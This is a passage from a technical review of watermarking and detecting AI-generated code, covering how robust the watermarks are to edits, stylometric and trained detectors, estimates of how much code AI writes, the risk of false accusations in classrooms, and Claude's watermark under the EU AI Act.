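*Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of whether watermarks in code survive editing. Two models, LLaMA-7B and CodeLlama-7B, solved HumanEval problems with two watermarks, the ordinary green list and Unigram, which uses a single fixed green list for the whole text. The functions averaged about 100 tokens and the detector caught fewer than 30% of them, so the researchers tested them in groups of three. Software then applied one kind of change five times in a row. The table shows the share of marked code that the detector still caught.

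| Change | Green list, LLaMA | Green list, CodeLlama | Unigram, LLaMA | Unigram, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 82% | 76% | 72% |
| Renamed variables | 57% | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| Added print statements | 58% | 61% | 32% | 26% |
| Added code that never takes effect | 38% | 45% | 1% | 3% |
| Wrapped statements in error handlers | 22% | 28% | 11% | 9% |
| Random mixture | 34% | 35% | 14% | 12% |

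False positive rates ranged from 0 to 6%. Unigram's losses are surprising because its green list is fixed, so editing one token can't change the colour of its neighbours. Repetition may explain the losses. A green name counts every time it appears, so a few names can supply much of the signal, and renaming one removes its whole contribution. The added code also had the same form each time, so if its usual tokens were red, every copy lowered the score.

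The edits were not very realistic. Few developers would add five useless statements to a short function or pick new names at random from a dictionary. The researchers describe all the changes as preserving meaning, but a program that prints extra words behaves differently, and an error handler can hide a failure that other code relies on.

### Formatting and comments

Formatting can't affect a mark stored in the syntax tree, because the tree contains no layout. In a test by Nie and colleagues, MATRIX still recognised 97–100% of marked programs after the formatter Black had reformatted them. SWEET did badly because the formatter had changed the sequence of tokens. The damage to a token-based mark depends on how closely the model's code already follows the formatter's style, since a formatter doesn't change code that already complies.

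Comments matter more for token-based marks, because prose allows many more choices of token than code does. *CODE ACROSTIC* (December 2025) measured how much of the signal was in prose by generating HumanEval answers with a small DeepSeek model and running the detectors on the full answers, then on the code alone.

| Scheme | Caught in full answers | Caught in code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 24.4% | 17.1% |
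| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% |

SWEET lost four-fifths of its detections under what the researchers call a comment removal attack. In their example, though, the text removed is an explanation below the function, the kind chat assistants often add. A developer who copied only the function into a file would leave out the explanation without trying to hide anything.

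To fix this, they mark only tokens that follow a "cue", a token after which the next one is hard to predict. They find the cues in advance by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text. The detector checks only the tokens after cues and doesn't need a language model. On code alone, its detection rate was double SWEET's, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the marked programs. Pass@1 was 51.2%, compared with 53.1% for unmarked code. A stronger bias raised detection to 59% but cut pass@1 to 37.8%. The researchers give no false positive rate for any of these detection rates, so they are hard to compare with those from other studies.

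### Renaming and restructuring

Much of the freedom in writing code lies in choosing names, so renaming can damage almost any mark. The loss depends largely on how much spare capacity the mark has. Choi and colleagues' smallest files averaged 41 lines and 12 variables. The detector recovered the 24-bit identifier from 98.4% of these files after four renames, but from only 1.6% after eight. In files averaging 463 lines, it recovered every identifier even after 32 renames. When the researchers altered every operand-order mark, recovery fell to 41.6% in the small files and 81.6% in the large ones.

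Because MATRIX marks both names and structure, Nie and colleagues still detected 96–99% of marked programs after random renaming and 92–98% after an automatic refactoring tool restructured them. SWEET detected only about 37% before any edit and 21% after renaming.

Renaming reduced STONE's detection rate much less in Choi and colleagues' experiment, which used a one-token context. They first corrected three errors in STONE's published software, one of which had produced the same green list at every position. At a false positive rate of 5%, STONE caught 55.4% of code after up to eight renames, but its weakness was that it caught only 60.4% of unedited code.

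*SynMark* (October 2026) tries to make a generation-time mark depend less on the exact preceding tokens. It stores eight bits as follows:

1. A small network reads all the code so far and assigns the current position one of four states, called semantic coordinates. The researchers train it on pairs of equivalent programs, so that matching places in both versions get the same state.
2. The key links each state to two of the eight message bits.
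3. The key, the state and the value of those two bits determine which tokens the software favours.
4. The software raises the logits of the favoured tokens, but sometimes by less if a keyword, operator or whitespace is the most likely token.

The detector recomputes the states from the edited code. A second trained network then gives less weight to tokens that look unreliable. The table shows the results on unedited HumanEval solutions.

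| Model | Unmarked pass@1 | Marked pass@1 | Message bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder | 40.2% | 37.0% | 80.3% |
| CodeLlama | 22.0% | 19.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 34.8% | 27.0% | 87.0% |

Guessing would get half the bits right. If errors were independent, 88.5% bit accuracy would recover the whole message about 38% of the time, and 80.3% about 17%. Adding the mark reduced the number of working solutions by 8% to 22%, far less than the four rival schemes did in the same test. Part of this loss may come from an exception in step 4, where the software applies the full bias if a favoured token is almost as likely as the top choice. The exception keeps the mark strong but leaves uncertain keywords unprotected.

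Accuracy was still 82.3% for CodeLlama and 83.8% for DeepSeek-Coder after software renamed every identifier. For OpenCoder, it averaged 77.6% after renaming and 64.2% after changes to loops, conditions and assignments. Adding comments or useless code lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers had trained the system on the same kinds of edits, so unfamiliar edits might lower accuracy more.

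The semantic coordinates helped less than expected from the design. Without the second network, OpenCoder's accuracy after renaming was 67.5% with either semantic coordinates or ordinary preceding tokens. The improvement under renaming came from the trained detector. The coordinates only determine which part of the message a token represents, and renaming still replaces the token that carries the evidence. After restructuring, the coordinates raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.3%, and they came with a much higher pass@1.

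### Rewriting by another model

Choi and colleagues asked five models to refactor 250 marked files without changing their behaviour, and did not mention watermarks. The identifier survived in 0–1.6% of the files with four of the models. It survived in 32.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, because that model often left some names or structures unchanged. *SynMark* explicitly excludes this kind of full regeneration from its claims.

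Other experiments found smaller losses. MATRIX recognised 51–54% of programs after GPT-4o rewrote them. However, Nie and colleagues measured false alarms only on unmarked code that had not been rewritten. They would also need to test rewritten unmarked code to find out how many matches arose by chance.

Javidnia and colleagues had two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, refactor code marked with SWEET and SWaRL. On HumanEval, SWEET's AUROC fell from 0.798 to about 0.70, and SWaRL's fell from 0.725 to 0.700 with one model and 0.684 with the other. Models this small may have changed the code less than a stronger model would. Choi and colleagues' test is also stricter than AUROC because it counts a mark as lost unless the detector recovers the entire identifier.

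*RoCoMark* (November 2026) goes further by training a watermark to survive rewriting by language models. Like SrcMarker, it encodes four bits by choosing a variable name and a combination of syntax changes. Training starts with simple automatic edits. A language model then rewrites the marked functions, and the network learns to represent each function and its rewrites similarly, so the decoder can read the same message from both. Next, the parts that place and read the mark train together on rewrites whose code still works. In the following round, the language model searches for rewrites that do more damage to the mark.

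More than 99.7% of working programs still passed their tests after marking. The AUROC was about 0.97 on unedited MBPP solutions and around 0.90 after software had renamed half the variables. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rewrote marked code. On the rewrites that passed the tests, the average AUROC was 0.742, and the decoder read 75.3% of the bits correctly. In rewrites by MiMo-V2.5-Pro, it recovered the full message 46% of the time, with a false positive rate of 4.6%. SrcMarker recovered the full message 36% of the time in the same test.

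Training against rewrites raised the AUROC after rewriting only modestly, from 0.706 to 0.741 after two rounds, and another round brought no further gain. The message's survival also depended heavily on the wording of the rewrite request. In a test before this training, the full message survived 57% of the time with the mildest request and 31% with the most sweeping one.

The paper illustrates the result with a function that adds up the even numbers at even positions in a list. RoCoMark renamed the list `ENDPOINTS` and turned the `for` loop into a `while` loop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced all the marked variable names but kept the `while` loop, and the decoder still recovered all four bits. SrcMarker and RoSeMary had kept the `for` loop, which DeepSeek changed into a `while` loop, and each lost at least one bit. RoCoMark's loop may therefore have survived because DeepSeek tends to write this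 function with a `while` loop, which is weaker evidence that the mark follows the program's logic. RoCoMark's renaming also makes the code harder to read, since `ENDPOINTS` is a misleading name for a list of numbers.

### Why harmless marks are easy to remove

Anyone can undo a harmless change without harming the program. If replacing `total` with `result` is safe, so is changing it back. The safest places for a mark are therefore also the safest places for an editor to make changes. Nie and colleagues build this symmetry into MATRIX, where every rewriting rule must have an exact reverse. They assume that outsiders don't know the rules, because anyone who did could strip the mark.

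Choi and colleagues prove more generally that a mark cannot survive a rewriter that uses only a program's behaviour and ignores its text. The marked and unmarked versions behave identically, so the rewriter's output has the same probabilities in both cases, and a detector could match the identifier only by chance.

The proof seems sound, but real models often reuse parts of the text they rewrite. RoCoMark's 75.3% bit accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, is a rough measure of how much carries over. Even this weak signal could be useful in a long file. If every function carried the same four bits, and they could be recovered with that accuracy after rewriting, 16 functions would give an average score of about z = 4. Nobody has yet shown that the accuracy holds across a whole file, and a more thorough rewrite would lower it.

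Token-based marks can disappear even if no model rewrites the code. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, enough reversible changes reduce detection to chance. In its experiments, ordinary minifiers, which shrink code before publication, brought the AUROC for SWEET, the green list and SynthID-Text close to the chance level of 0.5.

A mark does not have to damage programs to last. MATRIX breaks far fewer programs than SWEET and survives renaming much better. *SynMark* loses more working solutions than *RoCoMark*, yet it recovers only 64% of its bits after modest restructuring. The conflict limits what any mark can withstand from a thorough editor, but marks could still survive partial edits much better.

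A designer could put the mark in the choice of algorithm, where it would survive formatting and renaming. But two algorithms may differ in speed, memory use or the order in which they return equal items, so the mark could affect how the program runs. Other choices, such as how a large program divides its work among functions, are harmless. Reversing them by hand is tedious, which once gave the mark some protection, but a coding model can now reorganise a program on request. Dristi and Dwyer found, though, that rewriting can change what the program does.

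### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Backup marks and error correction work well when edits are limited, as they often are when nobody is trying to remove the watermark. Reformatting code or renaming a few identifiers leaves most of a well-designed rewriting watermark intact. Someone trying to remove the watermark can keep editing, and a public detector would let them check whether they had succeeded. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend restricting access to the detector and limiting how often anyone can test the same file. These restrictions also make independent checking harder for honest users.

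Routine editing can remove a mark completely even when nobody intends to remove it. The refactoring request that left almost no identifiers in Choi and colleagues' files is one a developer might make on any working day. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that somebody tried to hide the code's origin. In a classroom, a watermark will probably catch students who submit a model's answer unchanged but miss many who have another model rewrite it, whatever their reason.

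None of these experiments followed marked code through normal development, so they can't show how quickly marks fade in a real project. A model that refactors a file may also add its own watermark, and a later test may then identify that model but not the one that wrote the original code.

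## Recognising AI-written code by its style

A stylistic detector can work on code that was generated without a watermark or lost its watermark during refactoring. It relies on patterns in a model's code, such as the spacing, the amount of commenting and the constructs used most often.

### Telling human programmers apart

Researchers first used code stylometry, the measurement of programming style, to identify human authors. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, took C++ programs from Google Code Jam, an annual programming contest, and tried to work out who had written each one. They measured three kinds of features:

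- layout, such as tabs or spaces, blank lines, and whether an opening brace gets its own line
- vocabulary, such as how often each word and keyword occurs, how many comments there are and how long the lines are
- syntax, such as how deeply the author nests constructs and which kinds of node are directly connected in the syntax tree

Renaming a variable or reformatting a file leaves most of the syntax features unchanged. For 250 programmers with nine files each, the software produced about 120,000 features. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then correctly identified the author of a new file 98% of the time with 250 candidates and about 93% of the time with 1,600.

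Of the 928 most useful features, 44% concerned syntax and 1% concerned layout. That 1% understates the value of layout, because the original set had only six layout features, which would make up less than 1% of the 928 even if all six were selected.

Identifying AI-written code is harder than the task Caliskan-Islam and colleagues studied. They had a complete list of suspects and samples from each, whereas an AI-code detector must distinguish dozens of models, which can change their style on request, from all human programmers. They also found that skilled programmers and solutions to difficult problems were the easiest to identify, but homework in an introductory course is written by beginners solving easy problems.

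### How predictable the code is to a model

A language model tends to pick tokens to which it gives a high probability. A detector can therefore run a model over finished code and average the log probabilities of the tokens. A high average suggests that a model wrote the code. Some detectors instead use each token's rank, which is 1 for the model's top choice, 2 for its second, and so on.

Forced tokens dilute the difference between human and AI code, as they dilute a watermark's signal. If only 12 of a function's 57 tokens leave any choice, an average gap of 1 on those 12 shrinks to 0.21 across all 57.

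Another detector, DetectGPT, makes small random changes to a text and measures how far its probability falls:

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the original and x̃ is a changed copy. Changes usually lower the probability of AI-written text more than that of human-written text, because the model's original wording was already likely under the model. In code, though, a random replacement often breaks the syntax, which lowers the probability regardless of who wrote the code.

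In 2023, Lee and colleagues tried several detectors made for prose, including DetectGPT, on the Python programs they used to test SWEET. The AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.61. With a false positive rate below 5%, the detectors caught between 2.6% and 16.5% of the AI-written programs. The programs were short and the detectors are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they explain why researchers started building detectors specifically for code.

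### What spaces and blank lines give away

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Between Lines of Code*, began by looking for the parts of a program where human and AI style differ most. They took 10,000 Python functions from open-source projects, gave CodeLlama-7B the first line and comments of each, and had it write the rest. They then computed CodeLlama's average log probability for each kind of token in both versions, at a temperature of 0.2.

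| Kind of token | AI-written | Human-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | −1.13 | −2.74 | 1.61 |
| Comments | −1.50 | −3.03 | 1.53 |
| Operators | −0.94 | −1.84 | 0.90 |
| Literal values | −0.51 | −1.36 | 0.86 |
| Brackets and punctuation | −0.87 | −1.64 | 0.77 |
| Keywords | −1.70 | −2.13 | 0.43 |
| Names | −0.46 | −0.87 | 0.42 |

If these are natural logarithms, CodeLlama typically gave the whitespace in its own code about five times the probability it gave the whitespace in human code. People are less consistent, leaving a blank line between some blocks and forgetting it between others, or putting spaces around one operator but not the next.

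The gap is narrowest for names, which is surprising because much of the freedom in writing code lies in choosing them. This is probably partly because the average includes every later use of a name, and those uses are easy to predict no matter who wrote the code.

CodeLlama's functions were also shorter than the human ones and used a smaller range of words. Error-handling words, such as `raise` and `TypeError`, were more common in them.

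Shi and colleagues built a detector called DetectCodeGPT on the whitespace result:

1. The software makes 50 altered copies of the code. In each copy it adds either extra spaces in randomly chosen places or extra blank lines after randomly chosen lines.
2. A language model ranks every token in the original and in the copies.
3. The software compares the log rank of the copies with that of the original. A large increase suggests that a model wrote the original.

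Some copies no longer run, since spacing matters in Python, but this is harmless because the detector only scores them.

On code from six models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, DetectCodeGPT had an average AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.772 for plain log rank, the best of the older methods. It did best in 20 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. Its average was about 0.91 at a temperature of 0.2 but only 0.75 at a temperature of 1, where the model's choices are more varied. It also worked fairly well when the model used for scoring was not the one that had written the code. With StarCoder as the scoring model, the AUROC was 0.93 on StarCoder's own code, 0.92 on WizardCoder's and 0.87 on CodeLlama's.

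A formatter would probably remove much of this signal. The method is also less reliable on neatly formatted human code. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, every detector they compared misclassified a human-written function as AI-generated, apparently because its spacing was so regular.

### Comparing code with a model's rewrite

Another kind of detector has a language model rewrite the sample and measures how much changes. A model rewriting the `mean_above` function would probably keep `total` and `count`, since it might well have used those names itself. If a person had called them `s` and `k` and looped over index numbers, the model would probably change both names and the loop. A rewrite that closely resembles the sample therefore suggests that a model wrote the sample. Daniotti and colleagues cite a 2024 detector of this type, *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*.

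This approach needs only the model's output, so it works with closed models that don't disclose token probabilities. Like DetectCodeGPT, it can mistake plain, conventional human code for AI-written code, because the model will also return that code nearly unchanged. The result can depend on the rewriting model and the prompt, and each sample requires at least one extra model call.

### Learning the difference from examples

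A trained classifier learns from code samples whose authorship is known. The simplest classifiers use a few measurements that a person can check. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, started with about 30 features and kept two for their final system: the share of lines that are comments and the share of comment words that are verbs.

They also added rules of thumb. One is based on the name of the programming language appearing alone on a line before the code, as it did in about 5,000 of their 500,000 training samples. Chat assistants add this line when they format an answer, so it indicates careless copying and has little to do with programming style. Another rule flags a sample if more than 30% of its lines look like ordinary prose. In the training data, this rule caught 10.3% of the AI-written samples and wrongly flagged 0.1% of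 the human-written ones.

Larger classifiers learn their own features. Many are built by taking CodeBERT or a similar network, which turns a piece of code into a list of numbers, and training it further on labelled samples. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, used full language models instead. They gave the model the code, asked whether a machine generated it, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, and took whichever of those two tokens had the higher probability. Without further training, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters identified only 3.5% of the AI-written samples this way. After training, it was almost perfect on code of the same kind.

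### Familiar and unfamiliar code

SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition, tested how well such detectors work on code unlike their training data. Its call for participation, ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, mentions concerns about academic integrity, hiring and software security. Entrants trained their detectors on 500,000 samples of C++, Python and Java, all solutions to algorithmic problems. The 500,000 test samples also included Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, and research and production code.

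The competition used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 when there are two classes of similar size.

Chauhan and Nur (2026) achieved one of the best results, described in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*. They trained a network called UniXcoder on altered versions of the same code, including versions without the original names, so that it would rely less on superficial clues. The table compares it with other detectors.

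| Detector | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder (Chauhan and Nur) | 0.993 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| GraphCodeBERT (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.982 | 0.251 |
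| Three simple features (Yotkova and colleagues) | 0.648 | 0.639 |

The GraphCodeBERT result for unfamiliar code comes from a sample of only 1,000 programs. Berdichevsky and colleagues' official entry, an earlier version of their 32-billion-parameter detector, scored 0.730. Ispas and Nisioi came sixth of 81 teams with 0.737 (*Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026).

A detector's high score on familiar code is a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar code. The scores of the smallest and largest Qwen detectors differ by 0.005 on familiar code and by 0.339 on unfamiliar code. The three simple features are weak on both, but their scores barely drop on unfamiliar code, where they do much better than GraphCodeBERT.

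Yotkova and colleagues blame the drop largely on the training data, over 91% of which was Python. A network can learn how AI models typically indent Python, for example, but this is much less useful in C# or JavaScript. Berdichevsky and colleagues balanced their data by taking equal numbers of human and AI samples from each language. The smallest group had 9,225 samples, so this left about 55,000 of the original 500,000. They also found that longer or more aggressive training raised scores on familiar code but lowered them on unfamiliar code.

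However, new languages may not be the main problem. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, ran their detector on a related dataset and found relatively good results for C and C#, two languages absent from its training data. The organisers had not released the correct answers for the official test, so entrants couldn't tell how much of their drop in performance came from new languages and how much from new kinds of program.

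The cut-off also stops working on unfamiliar code. Skurla and colleagues' best detector scored 0.480 when it flagged samples with an estimated AI probability above 50%, and 0.698 when it flagged only those at 100%. The detector's confidence was evidently far too high, and a user with no labelled samples of the new code would not know how to correct it.

Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues had a similar problem with CodeBERT in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026). On unfamiliar code, the model detected 88% of the AI-written samples, but only 22% of the samples it flagged were AI-written. If a fifth of the test samples were AI-written, it would have flagged about 77% of the human-written ones.

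Detectors' performance seems to drop less on code from new models than on new languages and kinds of program, at least when the new models resemble the old ones. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained detectors reached F1 scores above 0.8 on unseen models in an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage. *AICD Bench* is much larger, with 2 million samples in nine languages from 77 models, including recent reasoning models. It tests new languages and new kinds of program separately and together. It concludes that current detectors remain far below practical usability, especially on unfamiliar, mixed or deliberately disguised code.

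### Naming the model and judging mixed code

In another part of the SemEval competition, teams had to identify which of ten model families had written a sample, or whether a person had. Ispas and Nisioi scored 0.422 and placed seventh of 34 teams. Random guessing would score about 0.09, so the detectors picked up differences between model families, but not reliably enough to establish who or what wrote a given file.

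Accuracy can be very misleading when most of the samples are human-written. Chauhan and Nur trained one detector that was right 88.4% of the time but had a macro-F1 of only 0.086. People had written 88.4% of the samples, so a program that always answered "human" would be just as accurate.

A third part of the competition had four classes: human, AI, mixed, and AI code written to look human. Skurla and colleagues scored 0.686 and came fifth of 32. On the related dataset, their detector did worst on mixed code, which it confused mostly with pure AI code.

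It isn't always clear whether code should count as AI-written. *AICD Bench* includes 100,000 mixed samples in which a model rewrote a program that a person had written. The person solved the problem, but much of the wording may be the model's, so the label "AI-written" could be right for the text but wrong for the idea behind it. Conversely, if a student retypes a model's solution with new names and untidy spacing, a detector may label it human-written even though the solution came from the model.

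The disguised samples in *AICD Bench* come from special prompts and from models trained on pairs of human and AI solutions to prefer the human style. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) included similar ones in DroidCollection, an earlier set of over a million samples. Ordinary users can partly disguise AI-written code by asking a coding assistant to match the style of an existing file.

### Estimating how much code AI writes

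Daniotti and colleagues built their detector to estimate how much of the Python code on GitHub was AI-written. Their training data started with about 4,000 human-written functions, most of them from 2018, before capable coding models existed. A language model described each function in English, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. This gave them pairs of human and AI functions that did roughly the same job.

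They trained a classifier based on GraphCodeBERT on these pairs and ran it on functions from GitHub. They counted a function only if the developer had changed more than 80% of its lines in a single contribution, so the study largely excludes small AI edits to existing functions.

The final version of the study, published in *Science* in 2026, covers more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI wrote 29% of new US functions, compared with 30.1% in their earlier draft. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, gives about 5% for the US in 2022. By the end of the study period, the share was 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%.

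Daniotti and colleagues corrected these shares for the detector's errors with the formula given earlier. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 27.5% of a large sample. The corrected share is (27.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 30%. The researchers need to estimate how many flags are wrong, but they don't need to identify which ones.

Random errors largely cancel out in a sample of millions, but the bias from a change in the detector's error rates remains, however large the sample. If people picked up habits from AI code and the false positive rate rose to 10%, the same formula would estimate a true share of 30% as about 35%. If newer models were harder to recognise and the detector caught only 60% of their code, the estimate would be 22%.

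The corrected US share was about zero in 2020, when hardly any AI-written code existed, so the false positive rate seems right for code from that time. The rate may be different for human code written in 2024, after two years of exposure to ChatGPT. Daniotti and colleagues included some more recent human solutions in the training data for this reason, but these were answers to benchmark problems. The AI samples all came from OpenAI models, so the detector may catch a different share of code written by other companies' models.

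Keeping a detector current requires new samples of both AI-written and human-written code. AI samples are easy to generate, and commit notes can identify some from real projects. New human samples are harder to obtain, because an unlabelled function written today may come from a person, a model or both.

Even Daniotti and colleagues averaged their results over eight functions at a time when they studied individual developers, rather than relying on single functions. The measured effects of AI use grew when they averaged over more functions, which they attribute to smaller measurement errors.

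### Judging one student

Suppose a teacher checks a course's 200 submissions with a detector that catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows the expected results if AI wrote 30% or 5% of the submissions.

| AI-written submissions | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (30%) | 48 | 7 | 87% |
| 10 (5%) | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |

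In the more honest class, a flagged student is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though the detector is equally good in both classes. In the other class, most flags are right, but seven honest students still face an accusation and the detector misses 12 of the 60 AI-written submissions.

The teacher could use the same results to estimate the overall share of AI-written submissions fairly well. With 55 of 200 submissions flagged, the corrected estimate is 30%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. This might be enough to justify changing the assignment, but it doesn't show which students used AI.

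All of this assumes that the 5% rate holds for this course. On familiar code, Berdichevsky and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter detector wrongly flagged only 199 of 47,695 human samples, or 0.4%, but the results on unfamiliar code suggest that the rate could be many times higher on a school's own students' work. If it were 20%, only 63% of the flags would be right in the first class and 17% in the second.

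Testing students repeatedly makes false accusations more likely. With a 5% false positive rate and independent errors, an honest student who submits ten assignments has a 40% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because a student who writes tidy, conventional code with plenty of comments may be flagged repeatedly. Several flags against the same student may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

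None of these studies tested a detector in a real course, so they can't show how often teachers accuse honest students. Detection is likely to be difficult in classrooms because students often begin with the same template, learn the same style rules and write short answers to easy problems, all of which leave less room for personal style. Many also learn from AI explanations and may adopt the style of their examples even when they write every line themselves.

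Comparing code with the student's own earlier work tests whether the style matches that student's, which is a narrower question than whether the code looks AI-written. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest a similar comparison when a student may have submitted the work of someone who took the course before. The teacher would look for the closest match in style among the previous year's programs, then bring both students in for "gentle questioning". With AI the comparison is less certain, because beginners' style changes as they learn and the earlier work may itself be AI-written. Questioning is still useful, since a student who wrote `mean_above` should be able to explain what happens when no number exceeds the limit.

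## Watermarks in deployed coding assistants and the European rule on source code

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. The watermark also covers code, although the European rule that prompted it excludes source code. Educational organisations can apply to use the detector, so a university that suspects a student of submitting Claude's code no longer has to judge by style alone.

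### What Anthropic claims about code

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which uses a secret key and the preceding words to determine choices that the software would otherwise make at random. It covers the chat app, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding assistant) and the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The table lists Anthropic's main claims about the watermark's effects and the basis for each.

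| Anthropic's claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| No mark where only one token will do | The mechanism, as long as the model is nearly certain of that token |
| Less marking in code than in some other kinds of text | The mechanism and the low entropy of code |
| Room for a mark in comments and other arbitrary choices | The mechanism |
| Negligible effect on the code itself | The mechanism, for average quality only |
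| No effect on the content, creativity or readability of text | Anthropic's internal tests and Google DeepMind's experiments |
| No extra tokens | The mechanism |

Anthropic gives the "4" after "2 + 2 =" as an example of a forced token. It also says the watermark doesn't apply where a different term would break a piece of code, but this is slightly simplified. The software has only the model's probabilities, so it can't identify which tokens would break a program. If Claude is unsure whether a comparison should be `>` or `>=`, the watermark key can determine which one it writes, and that may be the wrong one.

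Anthropic compares the watermark to playing Monopoly with moves taken from the digits of pi instead of dice rolls. The digits are no more favorable than dice, so on average Claude's programs should work as often as before. As with any distortion-free watermark, the key can still change which names, loops and bugs a particular answer contains.

Even the claim about averages depends on the settings. SynthID-Text has an option that strengthens the signal by slightly distorting the model's probabilities. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which implies that it doesn't use this option. But the announcement doesn't give the number of tournament rounds or competitors in each match, so outsiders can't verify this.

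The test results all concern text in general. Anthropic found no impact on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests. It also cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind served part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot with a watermarked model. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Neither method would reveal a rare change in what a program does, since few people who rate a chat answer test its code on edge cases such as an empty list. For code, Anthropic argues that the effect is negligible "by definition" and reports no pass rates.

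### Models, settings and the detector

By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Nearly all of them also carry the watermark when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A version of the page from before 10 November listed only partial support for four of the older models. The watermark works at the model level, so another company's code editor also produces marked text if it runs on one of these models.

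Six older models come with a warning: Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Their output may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes any of three settings from its default:

- temperature
- top_k, which restricts the choice to the k most likely tokens
- top_p, which restricts it to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p

Developers often lower these settings to get more predictable code, which weakens any distortion-free watermark. But the warning applies to any change, including a higher temperature, so part of the cause may be how Anthropic added the watermark to these models.

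In August, Anthropic promised that a detection service would be available soon, and it is now in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply, as can selected companies that are legally required to check their own Claude output. The eligible groups do not include individual developers who want to know whether a contractor used Claude.

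Those who do get access learn only that Claude may have written or processed the text. If a developer has Claude translate their own Java program into Python, the new file could carry the watermark because Claude chose every token, even though the developer designed the program.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market before that date, it took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies outside the EU must also comply if people use their systems' output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

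The law doesn't prescribe a method. Companies can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drew up. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission.

For most content, the code of practice requires at least two layers of marking, typically a watermark and digitally signed metadata. Free-form text has nowhere to keep metadata, so the watermark alone is enough, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. PPC Land (2026) reports that the drafters chose this threshold because current methods can mark 200 tokens with at least basic reliability, and that they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

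For code, a 200-token minimum is very optimistic. By the earlier green-list calculation, a 200-token function needs 57 free tokens, all green, to reach z = 4. That minimum would also exempt most of the short functions in the benchmark experiments.

In March, the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) had come closer to addressing this problem. It would have had signatories measure how false positives and false negatives vary with both length and entropy. A company that did this for code would learn how long a program must be for the watermark to be useful.

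The drafts also included ways of recording origin that don't alter the text. In December 2025, the experts proposed that providers issue a signed certificate with text output on request, and in March they reduced this to a recommendation. They also suggested that providers could keep a log of their systems' output and check disputed text against it. Freshfields notes that such logs are optional in the final version. Either method would suit code because it works even when the model has no choice of token, although a heavily edited file would be hard to match to a log.

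### How source code came to be excluded

The experts first treated code as a kind of text that was hard to mark. In the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in December 2025, they asked for feasible ways of marking "AI-generated software code (as a specific type of AI-generated text)". They listed very short texts as a separate problem, because marking could make them much less useful. By March, they had dropped the request about software code. They left questions of scope to guidelines that the Commission was preparing at the same time.

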